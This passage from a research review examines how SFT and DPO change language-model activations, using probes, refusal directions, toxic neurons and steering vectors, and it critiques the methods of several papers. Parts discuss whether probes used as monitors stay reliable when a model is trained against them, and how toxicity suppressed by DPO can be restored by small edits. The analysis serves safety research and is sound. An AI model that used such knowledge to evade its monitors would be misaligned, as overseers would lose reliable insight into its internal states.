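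Steering can mislead here too. Šekrst discusses an experiment in which Kim and colleagues (2026) built a vector from the difference between responses claiming consciousness and responses denying it. Adding the vector changed the model's statements about itself. This establishes an internal cause of those statements, but the vector may encode only the disposition to make the claim, in which case the result is not evidence about whether the claim is true.

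Better evidence would come from setting or measuring the model's internal state independently, asking the same question about it before and after training, and including unrelated questions to catch a general drift towards "yes" or "no". Concept injection lets researchers set the state for concepts such as bread and garlic. Macar and colleagues are unsure whether better reports about injected concepts predict reliable reports about states such as deception, which matter much more for safety. An unchanged report is no more reliable than a changed one, since Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's answers firmly denied an injection that had left a detectable signal in its later layers.

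## Activations measured before and after preference fine-tuning

A model's activations don't pass through its reporting policy, so researchers can look for internal change without asking the model about itself. They run the same prompts through checkpoints from before and after a stage of training and compare the resulting vectors. A base model and a finished assistant usually differ by SFT, preference fine-tuning and other training, so a difference between their activations could come from any of these stages. To isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning, researchers need an SFT checkpoint and the preference-tuned model trained from it, but many developers release only the base model and the finished assistant.

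### Ways to compare two checkpoints

Researchers can use cosine similarity to compare a prompt's activations in the two checkpoints, or to compare a direction, such as the refusal direction, computed separately in each checkpoint. In the second case, a high value means that both checkpoints separate the two kinds of prompt along nearly the same line.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole sets of activations. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of the two checkpoints, with one row per prompt, after subtracting each column's average. Then

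$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 when the prompts have the same positions relative to each other in both checkpoints, apart from a rotation or a change of overall scale. It is lower when the arrangements differ.

In probe transfer, researchers train a probe on one checkpoint's activations and test it on the other's. If the probe still works, both checkpoints encode the information along the same direction, with each class on the same side of the same threshold.

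These measures can disagree completely. Suppose that each activation has only two numbers and that fine-tuning rotates all of them by 90 degrees.

| Prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Harmful 2 | (3, −1) | (1, 3) |
| Harmless 1 | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Harmless 2 | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |

Before fine-tuning, a probe that checks whether the first number exceeds 2 labels all four prompts correctly. Afterwards, the same probe labels every prompt harmless and gets half of them right. The difference between the harmful and harmless averages has rotated from (2, 0) to (0, 2), so the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0. Yet CKA is 1, and a new probe trained on the second checkpoint would again label all four prompts correctly. A probe can therefore fail to transfer even when the model has kept the information. In a real network, later layers respond to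 particular directions, so a rotation this large would still disrupt behaviour unless those layers changed to match.

### Knowledge and truthfulness survive post-training

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with their finished Instruct versions. They also included SFT models that other groups had trained from the same base models.

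The researchers first used patching to find where the models store facts. For a pair of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", they copied activations from the model's run on the true statement into its run on the false one, one position and layer at a time, and recorded how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". The resulting maps of influential positions for the base and Instruct models had correlations of 0.98 or more on every dataset in both model families. The researchers had set all values in the lower half of the range to zero, so these correlations mainly reflect whether the same few positions matter in both models. Copying activations from a base model into a post-trained one nearly always worked, but copying them the other way often failed. The researchers conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds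 new ones.

For truthfulness, they subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones and used the result as a probe. They built each probe from five datasets and tested it on a sixth. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Base probe on Instruct | Instruct probe on Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 81.1 | 95.9 | 94.7 |
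| Spanish translations | 97.2 | 98.9 | 95.2 |
| Inventors' countries | 92.7 | 92.2 | 88.7 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 96.5 | 98.8 |
| Element symbols | 92.0 | 95.1 | 96.2 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1 | 80.9 | 82.5 |

The base model's probe works about as well on the Instruct model as the Instruct model's own probe does, so the truthfulness direction survived post-training. But the activations did change. On the cities dataset, the base model's probe was 15 points more accurate on the Instruct model than on the base model. Either true and false statements had moved further apart along the probe's direction, or all of them had shifted relative to its fixed threshold.

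Du and colleagues also investigated why post-trained models differ from base models in how confident their predictions are. Earlier work had linked confidence to "entropy neurons" in the last MLP layer, which affect how evenly a model spreads its probability across tokens without changing which token ranks first. Eight of the ten neurons that best fit this description in the base Llama-3.1-8B were also among the Instruct model's top ten, and their properties were very similar in both models. These neurons therefore don't explain the change in confidence, and someone who had checked only them could have wrongly concluded that the model's confidence had stayed the same.

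### The refusal direction changes more

The base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of the SFT and Instruct models. Du and colleagues then erased each direction from the Instruct model on harmful prompts and added it on harmless ones. The table gives the share of prompts the model refused.

| Source of the direction | Harmful prompts, direction erased | Harmless prompts, direction added |
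|---|---|---|
| No change to the model | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | 1% | 100% |
| Tülu SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had little effect on refusal in the Instruct model, whereas its truthfulness direction could still switch the Instruct model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE". But the comparison of refusal directions was less uniform, because Du and colleagues chose the layer and token position that worked best for each checkpoint. All three Llama directions come from layer 11, but the base model's comes from the fourth-last token of the prompt, the SFT model's from the second-last and the Instruct model's from the last. The base model also had a different prompt format. These choices, rather than training, may explain some of the difference between the directions.

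In two other families, the directions for the base and chat versions both come from the last token, so the problem of position does not arise. In Gemma-2-9B, the chat model still refused 87% of harmful prompts after the base model's direction was erased, compared with 0% after its own was erased. In Qwen-1.5-0.5B, erasing the base direction reduced refusals from 85% to 13%, while erasing the chat model's own direction reduced them to 4%. The Qwen result looks like a substantial success, at least for removing refusals, although Du and colleagues count both transfers as unsuccessful. Adding the base direction worked much less well in both models.

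The role of preference fine-tuning remains uncertain. Adding the base direction made the Tülu SFT model refuse 85% of harmless prompts, compared with 8% for the Instruct model. Du and colleagues suggest that DPO may have reduced the Instruct model's tendency to refuse. However, Meta did not train its Instruct model from the Tülu checkpoint, so the two models also differ in their SFT data. The DPO model that the Tülu project trained from its own SFT checkpoint would have been a better comparison.

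### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

The token position matters because a model can hold different information at different positions. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the last token of the user's request with the last token of the chat template that follows it, in Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Llama 3 refused 96.0% of harmful requests with the template tokens after the request and 58.9% without them, so its refusals depend partly on those tokens.

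At each position, the researchers averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused, $\mu_{\text{harmful}}$, and for harmless ones that it answered, $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$. They then scored other activations by

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless}}),$$

which is positive if $h$ is closer to the first average. The informative cases were the model's mistakes, in which harmfulness and refusal disagree. One harmless question that Llama 3 refused was about how to strangle options, which is a trading strategy. At the end of the request, such mistakes mostly lay with other requests of the same harmfulness. At the end of the template, they lay with other requests that had received the same response.

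The researchers also used steering to test the difference between the harmfulness and refusal directions. After a request, they asked the model "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests made Qwen2 switch from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No". The second result is weaker evidence than the first, because the refusal direction could favour negative words. The two directions also acted on different tokens, since the refusal direction had almost no effect when added only to the request's tokens.

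In a further experiment, they used SFT to train the model on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The model began to answer unseen harmful requests, but its harm score at the end of those requests hardly changed. A developer looking only at the refusal rate would see a large drop and might conclude that the model no longer recognised harm. The activations suggest that it still carried this information but no longer acted on it. This is the usual caveat about probes, which can detect information that a model does not use.

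The harm score's accuracy depends on the examples used to build it. Zhao and colleagues tested it on a moderation dataset from OpenAI, where the Qwen2 version detected 21.5% of the sexual content and 39.5% of the hateful content. Adding a few examples of the relevant kind to the harmful average raised these figures to 94.1% and 91.9%. A low score before or after training may therefore mean only that the probe doesn't fit the prompts. Zhao and colleagues suggest tracking the harm score through SFT and reinforcement learning, but did not compare checkpoints from before and after preference fine-tuning.

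### Larger shifts on safe prompts

Saha, Raina and colleagues (2026) set out to make that comparison in *MENTIS*, using a different measure. They compared instruction-tuned models with preference-tuned versions in four families: OLMo-2-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B and Tülu-3-8B. Their prompts came from LITMUS, a benchmark of 20,439 prompts labelled for safety and for the values they concern.

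The measure, which they call torsion, describes how activations turn between one layer and the next. Let $C_\ell$ hold the activations for a prompt's $T$ tokens at layer $\ell$, reduced to 64 dimensions and with the average over tokens subtracted. Then

$$M_\ell = \frac{1}{T}\, C_\ell^\top C_{\ell+1}, \qquad S_\ell = \frac{M_\ell - M_\ell^\top}{2}, \qquad \tau_\ell = \|S_\ell\|_F.$$

The matrix $M_\ell$ records how strongly each dimension at one layer varies with each dimension at the next. Subtracting its transpose leaves only the asymmetries, for example when dimension 1 at the first layer varies with dimension 2 at the next, but dimension 2 at the first layer does not vary with dimension 1 at the next. If both layers had the same activations, $M_\ell$ would be symmetric and the torsion would be zero.

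Saha and colleagues compute torsion in each checkpoint and take the difference. This measures the change in how much the activations turn, so it can miss other changes. The 90-degree rotation in the earlier example would not change torsion if it applied equally to every layer. The table shows the average increase in torsion from the instruction-tuned model to the preference-tuned one.

| Model family | Safe prompts | Unsafe prompts |
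|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.0059 | 0.0042 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.0078 | 0.0045 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0024 | 0.0016 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.0061 | 0.0042 |

In every family, torsion increases more on safe prompts, and the tests for each family make chance an unlikely explanation. However, even the largest increase is less than 1% of the torsion before preference fine-tuning, which was about 0.97 to 0.99.

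The Mistral and Llama rows have a more serious problem, because the paper's appendix lists the finished Instruct model as both the "before" and the "after" checkpoint. Comparing a model with itself should give no shift, and Saha and colleagues report a shift of less than 0.0001 when they tried it. Either the appendix names the wrong checkpoints or those two results don't measure preference fine-tuning. For OLMo, the appendix lists the right pair, an SFT checkpoint and a DPO checkpoint, and for Tülu it gives no identifiers, so the OLMo result is the most reliable of the four.

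Saha and colleagues argue that if alignment only taught models to refuse, the largest changes should appear on unsafe prompts. They suggest that changes are larger on safe prompts because these require the model to stay helpful in many different ways, while unsafe prompts trigger fairly uniform refusals. That is plausible, but a simpler explanation may be that most of the preference data taught the model to give better answers to ordinary requests. In that case, larger changes on safe prompts would be weak evidence about safety. The words with the largest shifts in OLMo included "also", "sources", "step" and "helpful", which fits a change in the style of ordinary answers.

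Torsion also rose more for concepts the benchmark treats as matters of value than for factual ones, although it rose most for "war", which the benchmark labels factual. The largest change was around layer 30 of 32 in OLMo and Tülu, layer 20 in Llama and layer 14 in Mistral. In Llama, the location of the largest change had a standard deviation of 13.4 layers across prompts, so layer 20 is not a meaningful location. The paper includes no interventions, and Saha and colleagues describe their results as correlational.

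### What SFT changes by comparison

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) reports measurements for SFT that can be compared with these, although it uses a different model and measure. Chopra trained separate copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on logical inference (MultiNLI), maths problems (GSM8K), refusals of harmful requests from WildJailbreak, and tool use. The first three copies were each trained on 2,000 examples.

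Chopra compared activations directly and also used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder expresses an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary, and many of these features have a recognisable meaning. The dictionary came from the model before SFT and stayed fixed. The table gives the cosine similarity between the original and the fine-tuned model on held-out examples.

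| SFT data | Activations, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

The activations look almost unchanged, but the features that describe them differ considerably. High cosine similarity can hide an important change if activations share a large common component. If training turned the activation (100, 1) into (100, −1), the second number would change sign, but the cosine similarity would be 0.9998. Even at a cosine similarity of 0.980, the difference between two vectors of equal length is 20% as long as either one ($\sqrt{2(1-0.98)} = 0.2$).

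The drop in feature similarity may also overstate how much the activations changed. Each feature is exactly zero below a threshold, so a small change in the activations can switch it on or off. The autoencoder was built for the original model and may describe the fine-tuned model's activations badly. Adding random changes of the same size to the original activations and passing the results through the autoencoder would have shown how much of a drop to expect from any change of that size.

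Like the other tasks, safety training changed layer 22 more than layer 7 by both measures in the table. Chopra nevertheless claims that safety training, unlike the other tasks, disrupts early layers most. His evidence is a count of 30 disrupted features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22 for the WildJailbreak model. But he took the ten most disrupted features for each unusual direction of change he found in a layer, so the counts show only that he found three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

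A language model sorted those features by their descriptions and put only 2 of the 30 at layer 7, and none of the 10 at layer 22, in the category for safety and sensitive content. Others concerned reasoning, formatting or unrelated trivia. Safety SFT therefore seems to affect much besides safety, just as preference fine-tuning changed activations on safe prompts in OLMo. But torsion and feature similarity have no common scale, so these studies can't show which method changes a model more. Testing that would require applying SFT and a preference method to the same base model with the same data, as later work on the refusal geometry of SFT and ORPO did.

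### Choosing preference pairs with a probe

If developers use probes to monitor a model, they also need to know whether preference fine-tuning makes the probes less reliable. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested this on the base version of Gemma-3-1B. They gave it toxic comments from online discussions, sampled five replies to each, and used DPO to train the model to prefer the least toxic reply to the most toxic one. They measured toxicity with a text classifier in one run, and in the others with either one probe or the average of ten probes on the activations at layer 20.

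The probes were evaluated by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random toxic reply above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. "Held-out" probes were trained on the original model's activations and played no part in DPO, while "retrained" probes were trained on the model's activations after DPO.

| Judge of the pairs | Toxic replies after DPO | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of retrained probes |
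|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before DPO, 23% of replies were toxic. Training on the probes' judgements reduced toxicity while leaving it easy to detect, and the probes that had chosen the preference pairs still worked (0.977 and 0.987). The model showed no sign of having learned to evade the probes, which many researchers worry will happen when a model is trained against a monitor.

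Wehner and Fritz write that retraining probes recovers high accuracy. In the two runs with probes, retrained probes reached 0.926 and 0.992, but the held-out probes were already as good. After ordinary DPO with the text classifier, the retrained probes did worse than the old ones. That model had the best behavioural score, but its remaining toxicity was the hardest to detect from its activations.

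That contrast comes from one run of each kind. Wehner and Fritz measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so 11% means 11 toxic replies. If the AUC comes from a test set of similar size, it could easily vary by several hundredths by chance. The toxic replies that remain after DPO may also be milder and harder for any probe to classify.

Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO preserves the signal because the model must distinguish the preferred reply from the rejected one. DPO may also preserve it because it never trains the activations against the probe. It uses the probe only to choose the text, and the loss then depends on the probabilities of that text. In their SFT experiment, by contrast, the loss included the probe's toxicity score directly, so training could lower the loss by changing the activations that the probe scored. The probes used in that training had a slightly lower AUC afterwards than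 probes had after ordinary SFT (0.942 to 0.958, compared with 0.974), but retrained probes reached 0.957 to 0.973.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Some differences between checkpoints come from how narrow the training data are. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 models, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, that researchers had trained for a single unusual purpose, such as treating false claims about baking cakes as true or giving risky financial advice. The paper compares the middle-layer activations of the original and fine-tuned models on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts unrelated to the training topic, and averages the difference.

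Even on text unrelated to the training, the average difference in activations before and after fine-tuning revealed what the model had learned. Converting this difference into words produced "culinary" for the model trained on baking. Adding it to the activations made a model write about its training topic when asked for something else. A language model given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

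Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the effect, which suggests that the models had overfitted to a topic present in every example. The paper therefore warns against treating such models as stand-ins for broadly trained chat assistants. The warning applies to Chopra's single-task copies of Gemma and to the models that Zhao and colleagues trained on a few hundred harmful requests. A model trained with DPO on only refusals could show a similar trace, and a large activation difference could then reflect the data's constant topic more than a change in how the model handles harm.

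Comparing a matched pair of checkpoints from before and after a stage of training can show that the training changed the activations on certain prompts, and in which layers, but not whether the change affects refusals. The harmfulness and refusal directions that Zhao and colleagues found are almost perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, and they are also distinct in Llama 3. Yet adding the harmfulness direction at the best layer made Llama 3 refuse 94% of harmless requests, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. The researchers could discover that the two directions had similar effects only by changing the activations and observing the model's responses.

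## Interventions on models trained with DPO

Researchers can find out what an internal change does by reversing it, copying it into another model or imitating it, and then observing the outputs. Several groups have done this with DPO, and they disagree about what DPO does to an unwanted capability. It might remove the capability. It might leave the capability in place but bypass it, so that a small intervention would bring the behaviour back. Or it might change the model so broadly that no small set of components accounts for the new behaviour, though the model could still keep the old capability.

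### Toxic vectors in GPT-2 Medium

The dispute began with Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, who studied toxic language such as swearing and insults. Their model was GPT-2 Medium, a base model with 355 million parameters and 24 layers. They treated each MLP layer as a collection of neurons whose outputs add up:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \phi(k_i \cdot x).$$

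The key vector $k_i$ and the activation function $\phi$ determine how strongly the input $x$ activates neuron $i$. The neuron then multiplies its value vector $v_i$ by its activation $m_i$ and adds the result to the residual stream. GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 of these neurons in each layer, or 98,304 in total.

To find the neurons that promote toxicity, Lee and colleagues trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments with toxicity labels. The probe took the last layer's residual stream as input and classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then searched for value vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. When they converted these vectors into words, most gave swear words, insults or sexual terms, and one gave words such as "delusional" and "arrogant".

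Subtracting the vectors from the last layer while the model wrote made its text less toxic, which suggests that the vectors affect behaviour. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, an automatic scorer gave the original model an average toxicity of 0.453. Subtracting one value vector reduced this to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's vector reduced it to 0.245.

The DPO training data consisted of 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the preferred continuation was GPT-2's own, and the rejected one came from a method that used the probe to push GPT-2 towards toxic text. DPO reduced toxicity to 0.208. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

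### Why Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses toxicity

DPO hardly changed the weights. Every parameter vector, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. But the toxic neurons became less active because the residual stream reaching them had shifted by a similar offset on every prompt, into a region where their key vectors respond less.

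The offset came from small changes to many value vectors in earlier layers, even though most of these vectors moved in the opposite direction to the offset. Lee and colleagues explain this by the activation function, which gives inactive neurons a slightly negative activation instead of zero. For example, if an inactive neuron has an activation of −0.1 and DPO changes its value vector by −0.02 along the direction of the offset, its output changes by $(-0.1)\times(-0.02) = +0.002$, which adds to the offset. Thousands of these contributions can add up to a large shift in the residual stream, although no single weight changes much.

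Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had left the model's capability for toxic text intact and that the model had learned to bypass it. They tested this by making a few of the toxic neurons in the DPO model easier to activate. Toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, about its original level, and perplexity did not get worse.

This result is good evidence against removal, because the toxic neurons still worked, but weaker evidence that DPO reduces toxicity mainly by keeping their activations low. Making these neurons more sensitive might also have made the original model more toxic, so toxicity could return this way however DPO had reduced it. The training data may also have made this result more likely, because the probe that identified the toxic neurons also guided the writing of the rejected continuations. DPO therefore trained the model to avoid text with the features that the probe detects.

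### How much do the toxic neurons explain?

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Andrew Lee, tested the explanation in GPT-2 Medium and three larger base models. They trained all four with DPO on pairs from the earlier study and measured toxicity with a different scorer.

They then used activation patching. In the original model, they set the activations of the toxic neurons to their average values in the DPO model and left the other neurons alone. If $T$ is the toxicity score, the share of DPO's effect that these neurons explain is

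$$\text{share} = \frac{T_{\text{original}} - T_{\text{patched}}}{T_{\text{original}} - T_{\text{DPO}}}.$$

For GPT-2 Medium, this gives $(0.545 - 0.465)/(0.545 - 0.210)$, or 24%. The share was 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. The toxic neurons here are the 256 closest to the probe's direction. Under a stricter definition, which required a neuron's value vector to convert into toxic words, the share was 20% in GPT-2 Medium and less than 2% in the other three models.

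The 256 toxic neurons matter far more than average ones, given that they make up only 0.26% of the MLP neurons in GPT-2 Medium and 0.06% of those in Mistral-7B. But in every model, most of DPO's effect came from outside these neurons.

### Small shifts in four groups of neurons

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron contributes to toxicity before and after DPO. With $w$ for the probe's vector, the change for neuron $i$ is

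$$\Delta_i = \big(m_i^{\text{before}} v_i^{\text{before}} - m_i^{\text{after}} v_i^{\text{after}}\big) \cdot \frac{w}{\|w\|}.$$

A positive $\Delta_i$ means the neuron adds less toxicity to the residual stream after DPO. The activations are averages over all 1,199 prompts and the 20 tokens the model generated for each. Only 52–58% of the neurons had a positive $\Delta_i$, and the others moved towards toxicity. The overall reduction was therefore the difference between two large sums that mostly cancelled.

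Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that became less toxic into four groups by the direction of each neuron's value vector and the sign of its activation before DPO.

| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | How the neuron becomes less toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Its activation falls |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Its activation becomes more negative |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Its activation rises |
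| Away from toxicity | Negative | Its activation rises towards zero |

The original explanation covered only toxic neurons with positive activations. Yang and colleagues patched all four groups of neurons together and reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did, or more. The table gives toxicity scores.

| Model | Original | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
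| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |

The grouping itself reveals little, because two directions and two signs allow only four combinations, and every neuron with a positive $\Delta_i$ must belong to one of them. Together, the groups contain more than half of all MLP neurons. The patch leaves out every neuron that moved the wrong way, which probably explains why it beat DPO in two models, as Yang and colleagues recognise.

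Yang and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how far a neuron's activation shifted and how closely its value vector matched the probe, and they call the shifts "largely random". If so, random shifts of the same size might also reduce toxicity if a researcher kept only the helpful ones. Testing this would show how much of the result depends on the selection.

The patches also failed to reproduce DPO's effect on perplexity. In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from about 7 to 15, while patching the four groups left it at 7. In Gemma-2-2B, perplexity rose from about 100 to 172 after DPO but not after patching. DPO therefore changed how these models predict ordinary text in ways that the average shifts of the four groups don't capture.

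Yang and colleagues agree with Lee and colleagues that harmful capabilities survive DPO, and describe them as "thinly masked". The two groups disagree about how DPO suppresses these capabilities.

In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) also present evidence of a broader change. They silenced one attention head or MLP layer at a time and measured how much the model's preference for a target answer changed. Some components supported the preferred answer and others opposed it. DPO "substantially reorganizes" these effects and can weaken the opposition without eliminating it. The experiments used models of up to 14 billion parameters on factual answers, film-review sentiment and summaries, so they show what DPO can do in general but not what it does to refusals.

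### Matching DPO without training

Yang and colleagues also imitated DPO by editing activations, which required no preference pairs or weight changes. They changed the activations of 55% of the MLP neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction reduced toxicity according to the probe.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the edited model and the DPO model both had a toxicity score of 0.241, so a developer who saw only that score could not tell which model had gone through DPO. Two other measurements differed. The edited model predicted Wikipedia text better than the DPO model, but its continuations overlapped less with the real ones (0.196 compared with 0.221).

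### DPO as one steering vector

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, argue that DPO acts like adding one vector to a model's activations. Their derivation starts at the output layer. A language model scores each token $y$ by the dot product of its final hidden state $h$ with that token's output vector $e_y$, then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = h \cdot e_y - \log \sum_{y'} \exp(h \cdot e_{y'}).$$

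The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

$$\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x) = h \cdot (e_{y_w} - e_{y_l}).$$

Moving $h$ along $v = e_{y_w} - e_{y_l}$ is the most direct way to widen this gap. Raina and colleagues infer that DPO shifts hidden states in the same direction for all prompts, $h_{\text{DPO}}(x) \approx h_{\text{base}}(x) + \alpha v$.

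The equation for the gap is correct for two single-token answers, but it does not imply that different preference pairs share a direction. A pair with "No" preferred to "Never" gives one $v$, and a pair with "Sorry" preferred to "Sure" gives another. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) makes the same objection and adds that, for longer responses, the equation is exact only where the two responses first diverge. Training also changes the model's weights, so how $h$ actually moves depends on every layer that produces it.

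The identity holds for any model with this output layer, whether developers trained it with DPO or another method. The SFT loss also pushes $h$ in a direction made of output vectors, so whether DPO produces a more uniform shift than SFT is an empirical question.

### Adding and subtracting the vector

Raina and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Llama-2-7B, which they trained with DPO on two general datasets of human preferences. They recorded the final hidden states of the original and DPO models on held-out prompts and averaged the differences. Most of the differences had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with the average. In a decomposition of the differences, the second-strongest direction was less than a tenth as strong as the first.

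This is strong evidence that much of the change in the final layer was the same for every prompt. But at a cosine similarity of 0.94, the part of a shift perpendicular to the average is about a third as long as the whole shift ($\sqrt{1-0.94^2} \approx 0.34$). Since no second direction is strong, that part must be spread over a dozen or more other directions. Any adjustment to particular kinds of prompt could lie in those directions.

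Raina and colleagues then added increasing multiples of the preference vector to the original model's hidden states. Automatic ratings of alignment improved and toxicity fell, but beyond a moderate strength the responses began to drift from what the prompt asked for. As they subtracted more of a vector from the DPO model's hidden states, its behaviour moved steadily back toward the original model's, and almost matched it once they had subtracted the full vector.

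These tests are hard to interpret because the paper defines the vector in two ways. It is the difference between two tokens' output vectors in the derivation, but the average shift from the original model to the DPO model in the cosine similarity measurements. The paper's conclusion treats the two as equal without showing that they are.

How the vector is defined matters most for subtraction. Subtracting the average shift from the DPO model's hidden states restores the original average by definition. Because the individual shifts were so similar, most outputs should also return to what they were before DPO, so the test adds little evidence beyond the cosine similarities. It would be much more surprising if subtracting a vector built only from token differences undid DPO.

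An SFT model trained on the same conversations would have been a useful comparison, because its hidden states might shift just as uniformly. Either a supervised loss or a preference loss can produce a single vector. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) trains steering vectors for refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, some with a supervised next-token loss and others with a preference loss.

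The DPO loss does not force a model to use one direction, either. Jafari and colleagues used the loss to train small additions to the attention weights on preferences about many different concepts. The resulting shifts varied with the context, and they matched a fixed steering direction more closely for some concepts than for others.

### A preference effect in the middle layers

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, locates the effect of preference training in a few layers. Chaudhury compared the base version of Llama-3.2-1B with Meta's Instruct version, using 80 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data. Chaudhury copied activations from the Instruct model into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much this changed the gap between the log-probabilities of the two responses. Copying activations from the middle layers changed the gap most.

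Chaudhury also used LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, to predict the effect from how much each layer's activations differed between the models. Of the 16 layers, only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, and it was negative (−0.18), so larger differences at layer 8 were associated with smaller gains. LASSO also tends to keep only one of several correlated predictors, and neighbouring layers are usually correlated. The regression is therefore poor evidence that layer 8 carries the preference.

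When Chaudhury patched in the reverse direction, copying base activations into the Instruct model, the model's preferences hardly changed. This suggests that the preference is not held in a single layer. If it were, replacing that layer's activations should have removed most of it.

Another result may be an artifact of the patching method. At layer 9, a patch with four components changed the log-probability gap by 161.6, about as much as the full patch (160.3). Chaudhury takes this as evidence that alignment occupies a few directions. But a change of 160 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by $e^{160}$, which is enormous for a change in preference.

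Activations recorded on a response also contain information about its words, so copying those activations could make the same words more likely. This would explain why patches from preferred responses widened the gap and patches from rejected ones narrowed it. Random noise had almost no effect, so disruption alone does not explain the result, but leaked information about the words still might.

It is also unclear whether the experiment concerns DPO. The figures label the tuned model "DPO", but according to the description of the method, it went through supervised fine-tuning. Either way, the effect could come from any stage of Meta's post-training.

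### Can all these descriptions be true?

"One direction", "localised" and "distributed" sound incompatible, but each describes a different measurement.

| Description | What the researchers measured | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassed (Lee and colleagues) | Activity of toxic neurons, and toxicity after making them more sensitive | GPT-2 Medium |
| Distributed (Yang and colleagues) | Effect of patching groups of MLP neurons | Four base models, 355 million to 8 billion parameters |
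| One direction (Raina and colleagues) | Shift in the final hidden state | Mostly Llama-2-7B |
| Localised (Chaudhury) | Effect of patching one layer at a time | Llama-3.2-1B |

If 100,000 neurons each changed their contribution along a toxicity direction by 0.001, with 52,000 contributing less and 48,000 contributing more, the total would fall by $52 - 48 = 4$. Each neuron's change would be only 0.025% of the net change, so the causes would be widely distributed, but the residual stream would still move by 4 along a single direction.

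A single layer can also seem to account for much of this effect, because copying the residual stream from a middle layer transfers whatever the earlier layers have added to it. A large effect at layer 8 therefore does not show that training mainly changed layer 8.

Lee and colleagues had already found that small changes across many neurons produced a shared offset in GPT-2 Medium. Yang and colleagues' activation edits similarly used many tiny changes, chosen to reduce toxicity along one probe direction.

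However, some claims conflict. Raina and colleagues find that DPO's effect is most concentrated in layers 22 to 30 of Llama-2-7B, close to the output, whereas Chaudhury finds little effect in the late layers of Llama-3.2-1B. The difference could come from the models or the measurements, and applying both measurements to one DPO model would help to show which. Raina and colleagues also claim that DPO leaves the model largely unchanged outside the steering direction. That is hard to reconcile with the rise in perplexity in Llama-3.1-8B or the reorganisation of component effects that Zhang, Guo and colleagues report.

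### Does DPO teach behaviour without belief?

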